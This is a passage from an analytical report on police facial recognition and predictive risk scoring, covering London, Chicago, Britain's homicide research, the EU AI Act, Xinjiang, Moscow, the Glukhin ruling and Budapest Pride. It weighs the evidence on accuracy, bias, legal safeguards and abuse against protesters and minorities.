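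Arrests are a better measure here than they were for SPOT, because the cameras were meant to find wanted people and the arrests show that they did. The effect on crime is less certain. The Home Office said that offences in Croydon, in south London, fell by 10.5 per cent during a six-month pilot of cameras fixed to street furniture. It compared Croydon only with its own previous year, so some of the fall might have happened without the cameras. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people.

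Those 2,700 people did not consent. The police put up signs but do not ask permission, and the law does not require them to. Someone who objects has to take another route, which at Carnival may mean missing the event. In a letter quoted by Briefly's *Less serious violence at Notting Hill Carnival this year, say police*, eleven organisations asked the Met not to scan the crowd in 2025, saying that the cameras treated everyone at a major cultural celebration as a potential suspect. The Met replies that it deletes the data of people who do not match, so an innocent person loses almost nothing.

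Both sides cite public opinion. The Met says 85 per cent of Londoners support its use of the cameras. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reported polling in which most Londoners had concerns about errors, racial bias, privacy or surveillance. The findings are compatible, because people can want the police to catch rapists and still worry about the cameras.

The growth of the watchlists is harder for the police to defend. The South Wales lists in the Bridges case held between 400 and 800 people, and Greater Manchester's now hold about 9,000. The Met's hold nearly 17,000, more than 20 times as many as the South Wales lists. Officers are unlikely to have specific reasons to expect each of those people on a particular high street that day. Longer lists catch more offenders, and a higher match threshold can keep false alerts rare, but longer lists also weaken the claim that the police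 are searching for particular people in a particular place.

The purposes of live facial recognition are also widening. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) described plans published in October to use live cameras for civil immigration enforcement. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people. A correct face match would not prevent this if the person's record was out of date.

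Outsiders also cannot easily examine which crowds the police choose to scan. When asked about a large march in central London, the Metropolitan Police confirmed that its policy does not require officers to record a decision not to use the cameras at an event. Without such records, nobody can properly compare the reasons for scanning a Caribbean carnival with the reasons for not scanning another crowd.

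### The law in late 2026

Parliament has never passed a law specifically about police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies, which the Home Office describes as a "patchwork". The department consulted on a replacement from December 2025 to February 2026 and announced its plans on 4 November in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new independent watchdog would check that forces follow the rules and could ask a court to stop any that break them. A legal code would set common standards, and the technology would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race.

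The proposed law would also allow police to use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. With thousands of names on a list, wanted people could be on almost any busy street, so the condition would restrain the police only if the code also limited who goes on the list.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff. When his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) was published on 17 November, he was still waiting for the government to introduce its Police Reform Bill in Parliament. Eight days later, a parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The government is paying to triple the number of camera vans in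 England and Wales, and the Metropolitan Police plans to have fixed cameras in the West End by the end of the year.

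## Predicting who will be violent: Chicago's list and later police models

A facial recognition camera finds only people police have already chosen to look for. In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using software to help make that choice. Its Strategic Subject List scored people by their estimated risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. The list covered street violence, which is much more common than attacks at mass events.

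### How the scores worked

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model. The first estimated the risk that a person with an arrest record would be murdered, using only that person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police once arrested Andre and Ben together, and somebody later murdered Ben, Andre had a first-degree link. If police had also arrested Andre with Carl, who never met Ben, Carl had a second-degree link. The model counted links over the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. It drew on research showing that gun deaths cluster among people who know each other.

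The first version of Chicago's list was based on estimates of who might be killed, but the police called the people on it "persons of interest". In March 2013 headquarters staff combined the scores with their own intelligence and sent district commanders a list of 426 people.

Later versions used more of each person's police record and predicted shooters and victims together. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the inputs included age at the latest arrest (younger people scored higher), arrests for violence and illegal weapons, and the number of times the person had been shot or assaulted. One version also counted drug arrests and gang membership.

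The department now scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people, equal to about 15 per cent of the city's population. Only arrested people had an identity number in the database, so a gunshot victim whom police had never arrested had no score, while a driver arrested for speeding could have one.

### What followed for the first 426

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) reported in *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND evaluation, that headquarters gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do with the list. They watched 48 presentations that commanders gave to their superiors, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact listed people, either at home or when they saw them. In one of the 22 districts, the commander or a deputy visited people with someone from a non-profit organisation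 to warn them that they were in danger.

The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so the RAND team built a comparison group from people left off it. The team could do this because headquarters had omitted some people with high scores, and districts with few high scorers had listed people with lower ones. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests, police contact and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group provided about as much information as 273 people.

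Over the following year, listed people were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list began. But the researchers found drops at least as large when they assumed a start date in one of the six preceding months, so the decline was already under way.

The study was too small to rule out a benefit. Its results are consistent with the list having cut the risk of being shot by about 60 per cent or raised it by about 75 per cent. A stronger reason to doubt that the list helped is that the police did little that could have protected anyone.

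Police did arrest more of the listed people for shootings, nine compared with five in the matched group. After statistical adjustment, listed people were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. They were also about 50 per cent more likely to have a recorded encounter with officers, though their arrests overall did not differ significantly. The extra encounters did not account for the shooting arrests. The department attributed the higher number of shooting arrests to detectives looking through the list for suspects after a shooting.

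The RAND team thought this might have improved justice by identifying more of the people responsible. That is possible, but an arrest is not a conviction, and detectives who look for suspects on a list will find more suspects there even if the people on it are no guiltier than others.

The list also missed nearly everyone it was meant to identify. Only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were on it. Those three were 0.7 per cent of the people listed, a murder rate 233 times that of residents with no criminal record, so the score had some predictive value. But even if the police had known how to protect everyone on the list, they could have prevented few deaths.

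### The inspector general's findings

When RAND published its evaluation, the department replied that it was already using version five. The inspector general later found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five.

By then the scores had spread beyond district commanders. Any officer could look them up, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Prosecutors, the county sheriff and the mayor's office also received some scores, though senior police staff wrongly told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. The public knew little about this until 2017, when the department released a version of the list after the Chicago Sun-Times sued, according to the newspaper's report in the AI Incident Database.

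The scores were also out of date. The department did not recalculate them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score, and a man first arrested in 2017 had none. Officers misunderstood the scores too. One commander guessed that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16 per cent as gang members.

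The most serious criticism was that the model counted an arrest as evidence of guilt even if prosecutors had dropped the case or a jury had acquitted the person. Under police rules, someone who received an official warning because of their score could face harsher charges at their next arrest. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the programme may in effect have punished people for crimes they had not been convicted of.

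The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. Its federal grant, part of $3.8 million spent on the models, had run out a month earlier. In August, the department still did not have its own copy of the algorithm.

### How arrest records distort a score

Even arrests of guilty people can bias a model, because they depend on where officers look. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 young men, 500 of whom carry illegal guns. Police patrol the first twice as heavily and catch 100 of the gun carriers there, against 50 in the second. A model trained to predict gun arrests will rate men in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although the same share of men carry guns in both.

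Testing the model against later arrests will not expose the mistake. If patrols stay the same, next year's arrests will again be twice as high in the first neighbourhood, and the predictions will look accurate. If commanders send more officers there because of the scores, the gap in arrests will grow, and the next version of the model will be trained on the wider gap.

Chicago offers only partial evidence of this loop. Officers had more encounters with listed people but did not arrest them significantly more often overall. It is not known whether, or by how much, the scores overstated the danger from black residents, because nobody knows who committed most of the city's shootings. In the early 2010s, police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10 per cent of non-fatal shootings.

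### Predicting who will be shot

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by predicting only victims. Police records miss most shooters but include nearly everyone who is shot, because almost all gunshot victims seek medical care and Illinois requires hospitals and doctors to report gunshot wounds to the police. Whether a victim appears in the data therefore depends much less on how officers treat their neighbourhood.

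The researchers used Chicago police records from 1999 to 2019 to score people with at least one arrest, or at least two reports as a crime victim, in the previous 50 months. They calculated 1,411 variables for each person, including past arrests, past injuries, and the arrests and injuries of people involved in the same incidents. They trained the model on earlier periods and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018, using only information available before that date.

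| Group | People | Shot within 18 months | Share shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | 500 | 83 | 16.6% |
| Highest predicted risk | 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% |
| Everyone the model scored | 327,181 | 2,827 | 0.9% |
| All of Chicago | 2.7 million | 4,244 | 0.2% |

Of the 500 people ranked highest, one in six was shot, 106 times the city's average rate. Much of this accuracy came from simple facts. An ordinary regression, a much older and simpler statistical method, used only ten facts about each person and found 419 victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest.

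The predictions were also about right on average for black, white and Hispanic people, although black residents are heavily over-represented in police records. Leaving out people's own arrest records reduced the number of victims the model found in the larger group from 486 to 432. Arrest records can therefore be biased and still be useful, provided that the outcome being predicted is measured fairly. Heller and colleagues warned that predictions can be right on average for each group and still rank individuals unfairly. For example, the model might rank a man too high because police patrol his street more than others in the same area.

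The model left out a third of the city's shooting victims because they had too little recent contact with the police to get a score. A programme for the 4,244 people at highest predicted risk would have served overwhelmingly black men, most of them young, and almost no women.

### Why the researchers wanted help, not enforcement

Five in six of the top 500 were not shot. Offering a job or counselling to someone who would have been safe anyway wastes money but is unlikely to hurt him, whereas police attention can harm him and the people around him. American law also requires officers to have reasonable suspicion before they stop a car, and a score alone may not amount to that. Above all, the model predicts who will be shot, and the researchers could not test whether the same people were likely to shoot others.

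They estimated that a programme able to halve the risk for the top 500 would be worth up to $190,900 per person, because each shooting costs victims and society so much. The evidence that such programmes work is mixed. A Chicago project called READI offered jobs and therapy to men at high risk, some picked by a similar model and others referred by outreach workers. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of READI that found no statistically significant change in its main measure, an index of serious violence. But among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 per cent, and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43 per cent. The benefit was concentrated among those whom the model also rated as high-risk. Combining the two methods seems to have helped because the outreach workers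 knew who would accept help and the model identified who most needed it.

### Why an attacker in a crowd is harder to find

Heller's model would do badly at a stadium gate, because attackers are much rarer there than shooting victims were among the people it scored. One in six of the 500 people it ranked at highest risk were shot, compared with nearly one in 100 of everyone it scored, so being in the top 500 multiplied the odds of being shot by about 23. If a tool of equal power screened 80,000 spectators, one of whom was an attacker, a person it flagged would have only about a one in 3,500 chance of being the attacker. The tool would also be very unlikely to flag the attacker, since the model's top 500 included only 3 per cent of the shooting victims in the scored group.

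The researchers could also learn from thousands of recorded shootings and check their predictions against later ones. Attacks on concerts are too rare for this. The programme could be voluntary because a man at risk of being shot has a reason to accept help, whereas an attacker has reason to refuse it.

### Britain's homicide research

In 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British government programme called the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice had begun it in January 2023, at the request of the prime minister's office, to find out which facts about offenders predict that they will kill.

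In the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), officials described the project as research that would not affect any individual. They wanted to know whether newer statistical methods would improve on the ministry's existing risk scores, and whether adding local police records would help. Everyone studied had at least one conviction from before 2015 and a full assessment by probation staff.

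Statewatch found that Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. The data covered mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, and the ministry expected these "health markers" to have significant predictive power. This may be compatible with the ministry's account that the data covered only convicted offenders, since an offender can also appear in police files as a victim or a missing person. Other documents referred to the system's "future operationalisation", which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that it was only research.

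Chicago should have tested its model on past cases before anyone used it. Outsiders can judge such a test only if they can see it. In the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), officials said they had not carried out any internal review. After the disclosure, a spokesperson promised a report "in due course", according to ZME Science, but the ministry does not appear to have published one.

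The results are likely to be modest for two reasons. Murder is rare even among people with convictions, and the RAND researchers observed that someone at "very high risk" might have a 1 per cent chance of involvement in a homicide in a year. The ministry's own research also found that its existing reoffending scores, which inform sentencing and release, were less accurate for black, Asian and mixed-race offenders than for white ones.

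### London's ranking of men accused of violence against women

London's police already use a ranking in their daily work. Their V100 programme, launched in 2023, tries to find the 100 men who do the most harm to women and girls. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023) explains the method, which doesn't use machine learning. For each offence a man has been accused of in the past year, a program looks up the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point. It then adds up the days and ranks the men by their totals.

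A person can enter the ranking without a conviction, but only with accusations from at least two different dates. In an early analysis, 92 per cent of the top 100 had been accused of murder or rape. Staff check each name for errors, and senior officers can remove a man if an earlier investigation established his innocence. Officers take on about 15 new cases at a typical meeting.

The ranking depends less on patrols than Chicago's did, because about 80 per cent of the reports in that early analysis came from victims or witnesses who named the suspect. It can still miss men whose victims never go to the police. It mainly ranks existing accusations, which detectives can investigate, whereas Chicago's list scored people for being arrested alongside someone who later died.

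Charges for violence against women are difficult to secure, so once a man is on the list, officers may pursue him for any crime they can prove, including theft. Supporters say this takes dangerous men off the streets and gives frightened victims time to come forward. But two men who commit the same theft may be treated very differently because of accusations that no court has tested.

In June 2026 the Metropolitan Police reported that targeted men had caused 54 per cent less harm than predicted. *Met cuts harm against women by London's most dangerous men* attributes the figure to a University of Pennsylvania professor's study of more than 25,000 offenders. A large fall is plausible, since the programme had led to more than 200 convictions. But police select men after an unusually harmful year, and many would have caused less harm the next year anyway. In its summary, the force does not explain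 whether the predictions allowed for this, and it mentions no comparison group.

Officers' judgement, the alternative to a formula, may be worse. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) examines how well officers in England and Wales predicted whether an abuser would seriously reoffend. They predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance. The researchers had to correct for the possibility that an officer who predicts violence also prevents it, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The same problem affects any evaluation of a system after police have acted on its flags.

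Police in Cheshire and Merseyside began a year-long project with the computer company Dell in July 2026. According to the College of Policing's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data*, the project will test whether newer software can identify high-risk offenders against women.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union has banned some systems of this kind. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. AI may still support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

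Under this rule, a stadium could not use AI to score how likely ticket-holders are to attack, based on their age, address and nationality. Detectives with a witness statement about a named man could use software to help assess it. Heller's model would fall outside the ban because it predicts victims.

Chicago's headquarters staff adjusted the first list using their own intelligence. Because the ban includes the word "solely", a police force could argue that such a step takes its system outside it. In February 2025 guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission advised that any additional element must be real and meaningful. As an example of a banned system, it described one that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Predictions about places are generally allowed.

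The EU's AI Act also covers only AI, and its definition leaves out simple rules written entirely by people, so V100 would probably not be covered even if London were in the EU. Police could treat a man just as severely because of a simple sum as because of a machine-learning score, though data protection law would apply to both. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency's search for terrorists may fall outside it. It exempts research and testing before a system comes into use (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a project like the British homicide research would probably be lawful at that stage.

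Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other bodily data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover spectators, so a machine like FAST at a stadium gate would be classed as high-risk rather than banned, as lie detectors at borders are.

The rules on live facial recognition are tighter than Britain's. Police may use it in public places, including stadiums and concert halls, only in a country that has passed a law permitting it, and only for three purposes:

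- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find someone suspected of one of a list of serious crimes

A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The man wanted for the machete attack at Notting Hill Carnival would probably have qualified as a target, but the registered sex offenders who were routinely checked there probably would not.

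In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act without weakening any of these bans. It added bans on AI systems that produce child abuse material and on those that make intimate images of people without their consent. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, gives 2 December 2026 as the date by which the newly banned practices had to stop. The amendment also postponed the conditions for high-risk systems, to 2027 for some and 2028 for others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Emotion recognition aimed at a crowd and police software that combines profiling with other evidence do not have to meet these conditions until December 2027.

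## Flags against groups and protesters: Xinjiang, Moscow and Budapest

Police in Chicago and London used scores and watchlists mainly to look for violent people, and critics worried mostly about people the police had misjudged. A government can also use these tools to single out people for their beliefs, ethnicity or dissent, and then even an accurate flag can do great harm. Officials in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used them this way on a huge scale, and police in Moscow have stopped known protesters in the metro. In 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed facial recognition of people who attended a banned Pride march.

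### Xinjiang: what the platform collected

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Since late 2016 the authorities have subjected them to mass detention and close surveillance in what the government calls a campaign against violent terrorism. By credible estimates, officials have held up to a million people in "political education" camps. Police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to investigate. It combines data about residents and alerts officials to anyone it flags as suspicious.

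Most of what outsiders know about the platform's rules comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the phone app through which officials exchange information with the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could not log in or examine the central system, so their evidence is strong on what officials had to look for but weaker on how the central software chose people.

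Officials used the app to record details such as a resident's height, blood type, car colour, religion and relatives, and linked them to their national identity number. The platform also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles. It collected data from checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards. Officials checked phones for 51 internet tools that the authorities considered suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and software that hides a user's browsing. They also had to investigate people whose relatives had gone abroad or obtained a new phone number.

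The state-owned company behind the platform had announced in 2016 that it would flag unusual activities to predict terrorism. Human Rights Watch found that many of the rules were simple. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an official to find out why.

When a household's electricity use looked abnormal, the platform sent an official the dates and the meter reading. The official investigated and chose an explanation from a menu, which included new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and "no explanation". The official then recorded whether the police should look further. Officials later weighed alerts with other information about a person and sent some people to the camps.

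The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. A few had a plausible connection with violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives. Others included people who had raised money for mosques "with enthusiasm", given up their smartphones, or seldom used their front door and avoided their neighbours. Rules this broad are bound to flag huge numbers of harmless people when applied to a whole population, as Pollanen's model of accumulating indicators predicts.

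### The reasons on the Aksu list

A leaked spreadsheet links these rules to actual detentions. It names more than 2,000 people whom officials in part of Aksu prefecture detained between 2016 and 2018, and gives a short reason for each. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes how the group checked the file. For instance, Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and a foreign phone number in one entry belonged to the detainee's sister.

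That detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, had received four calls from her sister's number in March 2017. The platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Officials detained other people for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, having too many children, travelling without telling local officials, or repeatedly switching off their phones. One man was detained for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and another for not paying rent on his land. Some entries listed no act, only that the person was untrustworthy or had been born after the 1980s.

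Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 per cent of the list, but did not allege that any of these people had committed, supported or plotted violence. Only about a fifth of them, roughly 40 people, were accused of downloading or sharing forbidden material. The rest were mostly relatives of people accused of this or already detained. Even if all 40 had been dangerous, the other 98 per cent of people on the list would not have been.

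Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, although Uyghurs make up only about 80 per cent of the area's residents. If ethnicity had played no part in selection, the list would have included about 400 people from other groups. Yet most of the app's criteria, apart from the religious ones, were worded neutrally. Other lists may exist that include people from other groups. If not, ethnicity affected the result through the religious criteria, or through officials' choices of whom to question or whom to detain.

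Human review did not protect people. An official told Human Rights Watch that local authorities had filled arrest quotas by accusing drunkards, people who argued in the street and "lazy" people of extremism. Later, tired officials cleared people by asking leading questions, such as whether they had been working in the fields all week. Because of both practices, the official record cannot show whether the alerts were accurate.

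The Chinese government presents the system as a precise defence against terrorism and, according to Oudtshoorn Courant's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020), has described the camps as vocational training centres. Xinjiang had suffered real attacks, including a 2014 bombing at a market in Urumqi, and in 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. But Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the authorities can punish an "abnormal" beard. The number of arrests therefore does not measure how much violence the campaign prevented.

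### Moscow: stopped on the way to a protest

In May 2022, Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, held up a home-made poster reading "Peace to Ukraine" in central Moscow. A little over a week later, police stopped him as he entered the metro on his way to an anti-war protest and told him that the facial recognition system had flagged him for his activism. They released him without charge, then detained him again on his way home. An anti-extremism police officer advised him to avoid demonstrations because he had a young child.

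His account appears in Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police also began to use the cameras before protests. Reuters interviewed 29 critics of the Kremlin whom police had stopped in the metro. Seven said officers had told them the purpose was to stop them protesting. At least 12 had signed a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement that they had been warned. Police held them for ten minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them.

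OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors repression, counted 595 known uses of facial recognition against dissenters in *The stalker state* (2023), of which 141 were preventive. The count covers only cases that people reported or that the group could trace. Police made 121 of the 141 preventive detentions on three public holidays (Victory Day, Russia Day and Flag Day), according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, which makes coincidence very unlikely. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022), officers told some of the people they stopped on Russia Day that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin".

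Court papers that OVD-Info published describe the procedure. In one case, officers testified that an operator of Sphera, the metro's system, had texted them about a woman on its list "for participation in a rally". They asked her to leave the train and took her to a police unit. She had previously been fined for discrediting the army. In another case, officers detained a man two minutes after the alert.

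Moscow's authorities have justified facial recognition as a way to make the city safer. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia*, they reported that the metro cameras had detected 221 wanted criminal suspects in one month. That may well be true, but the same cameras can identify a pacifist as easily as a robber, and only the watchlist determines which of them officers stop.

Drawing on leaked Kremlin documents, Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) reported that Russian authorities had tested the facial recognition system on football fans at the 2018 World Cup. Police later used it to arrest people who had attended the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

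### Glukhin v Russia

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities were prosecuting for breaking the rules on protests. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin within two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. Under Russian law, a solo protester needed to notify the authorities only if he used a "quickly (de)assembled object". A court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about €283.

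In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. Glukhin could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that police had used it, since the government offered no other explanation for how quickly they had identified him. This matters to people who suspect they were secretly flagged, because a state could otherwise defeat all their complaints by keeping no records.

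The Russian government argued that Glukhin had committed an offence and that the police had acted lawfully. The judges found that his protest had been peaceful and had endangered nobody, and that the law let police use facial recognition for any offence, however trivial. They held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. They also treated data about someone's part in a peaceful protest as especially sensitive, because it reveals political opinions.

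Cocito (2024) stressed that the judges in *Glukhin v. Russia* called the technology highly intrusive but did not find it inherently incompatible with human rights. A police force looking for a violent offender at a demonstration could still try to justify its use.

Russia refused to comply with the ruling. It had left the Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, in 2022, and the court cannot rule on anything Russia did after 16 September of that year. In Russia, OVD-Info had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits over preventive stops by the end of 2022. As of August 2023, the first-instance courts had sided with the police in every case OVD-Info knew of.

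### Budapest: a banned march and a threat of fines

Hungary belongs to both the EU and the Council of Europe. In March 2025 its parliament, where Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party held a large majority, banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or gender change to people under 18. The ban targeted the annual Budapest Pride march. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify attendees. The government said it was protecting children, whose welfare it ranked above the right to assemble.

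This law required no prediction about the marchers, since attending was itself the offence. It closely resembled the Glukhin case, which also involved a minor offence, a peaceful act and a camera to find the offender. Parliament voted less than two years after the European judgment in that case.

Police banned the Budapest Pride march, but the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event that did not need their permission. It went ahead on 28 June 2025, and the organisers estimated the crowd at 350,000 to 400,000 (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). Police did not break it up, and in July they announced that they would not pursue the participants. Prosecutors charged the mayor, but the authorities had dropped the charges by June 2026 (Lavers, 2026, *Charges against Budapest mayor for organizing Pride march dropped*).

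By then Orbán had lost an election, and Péter Magyar's government had taken office in May. The 2026 march took place on 27 June without restrictions, but the law that allowed the ban was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the civil liberties group TASZ, told Czene he suspected that the police had banned the 2025 march on Orbán's instructions and had not restricted the 2026 march because the government had changed. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that campaign groups had asked the government and parliament to repeal provisions that officials could still use against marchers.

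On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). This removes the stated reason for banning Pride. It is less clear how the vote affects the police power to use facial recognition against people who commit minor offences. That power could apply to other banned assemblies.

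### Error and abuse

A flag is an error when it falls on the wrong person. London's cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother, and officials in Aksu detained someone whose lost identity card another person had used. A flag is an abuse when officials flag the person they intended to, but for a lawful act, such as Ms T's conversation with her sister abroad or Chernyshov's holding up a poster.

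Better software can reduce errors, but it also makes abuse more effective. By its operators' own aims, the Moscow system probably had high precision, because many of the people on its list had protested before and might have done so again. The base-rate problem is also much smaller when the targets are religious believers or government critics, who are far more common than attackers and whose beliefs or opinions are often easy to observe.

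A lawful act can be good evidence of danger, as Salman Abedi's return from Libya was when combined with what MI5 already knew. Officials can take such an act into account without abuse if they are trying to find out whether the person plans violence, and drop the matter if nothing supports the suspicion. The officials in the Aksu records failed that test. They sent one man to a camp because they could not "eliminate" their suspicion of him, which reversed the burden of proof. In Moscow, the promises that police demanded show that they wanted to prevent protest itself.

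Abuse is also difficult to identify when a government first makes the act unlawful. Hungarian police who fined a marcher would have been enforcing a valid national law against the right person. Calling that abuse requires a standard that a parliamentary majority cannot change by itself, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. France's unexplained refusal of some activists' applications during the Olympics is harder to classify, because the state may have feared disruption or disliked their politics.

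### Do people stay away?

The UN human rights office reported in 2020 that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear that cameras could identify them. The judges in Glukhin said that facial recognition "could have a chilling effect" on protest. Neither statement measures the effect, which is difficult to do because nobody can count the people who stayed at home.

Survey evidence is consistent with this. In research published in 2019 by the London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body, more than a third of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Some of them would probably go anyway, since it is easier to say you would miss a concert than to miss it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied what people did, and found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden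 revealed the extent of US surveillance in June 2013. But people may react differently when deciding whether to join a crowd, where others share the risk, than when reading alone at home.

Budapest seems to contradict the idea of a chilling effect. The organisers' estimate for the banned march was far higher than the "tens of thousands" reported in ABC News' *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride* (2026) for the unrestricted march a year later. Different people made the two estimates, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Many people evidently came because of the ban, to protest against the government. Each marcher's chance of a fine also fell as the crowd grew, since officials would have had to process hundreds of thousands of cases.

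Total attendance may not show that some people stayed away. A teacher who feared for her job, or a man who had not told his family he was gay, may have stayed at home while several supporters who risked less went instead. To detect this, researchers would need to ask people before and after an event whether they had planned to go, and why they changed their minds.

In Moscow the cameras were only one part of the threat to protesters. Russians who criticise the army risk fines and prison sentences of up to 15 years, so it would be hard to tell from a fall in protest how much the cameras contributed. Chernyshov handed out anti-war badges in June 2022, a month after his first detentions, and police detained him in the metro again in June, August and September. The stops worked mainly by keeping people like him physically away on the day, rather than by persuading them not to protest.

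### Do legal safeguards keep democracies from this?

Defenders of screening often say that Xinjiang and Moscow are irrelevant to countries with independent courts, a free press and privacy laws. Human Rights Watch partly agrees. It wrote that such safeguards help to expose and check abuses, but that surveillance powers can erode institutions even in democracies.

French judges wholly or partly suspended or annulled 29 per cent of the Olympic restriction orders challenged in court, while OVD-Info knew of no Russian court that had ruled against a preventive stop. In Xinjiang, neither prosecutors nor courts appear to have had any part in the detentions. More information also becomes public in democracies. French MPs published figures on their government's orders, whereas outsiders learned about the Aksu detentions from an anonymous leak.

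Hungary's parliament openly passed the 2025 law about six weeks after the EU's ban on most live facial recognition by police began to apply. That ban does not cover searches of photographs taken earlier. The AI Act requires those searches to be linked to a crime or a missing person, and the petty offence of attending a march would not qualify. But the EU has postponed this requirement, along with the other conditions for high-risk systems, until December 2027. In June 2025 the marchers' protection came instead from a mayor's defiance and an enormous crowd, and ten months later from an election.

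Safeguards also tend to work slowly. The Lyon court annulled an order against a left-wing activist in November 2026, after the demonstrations he might have joined. Glukhin won his case almost four years after his arrest. A protest usually matters on a particular day, so a later remedy cannot restore the chance to take part.

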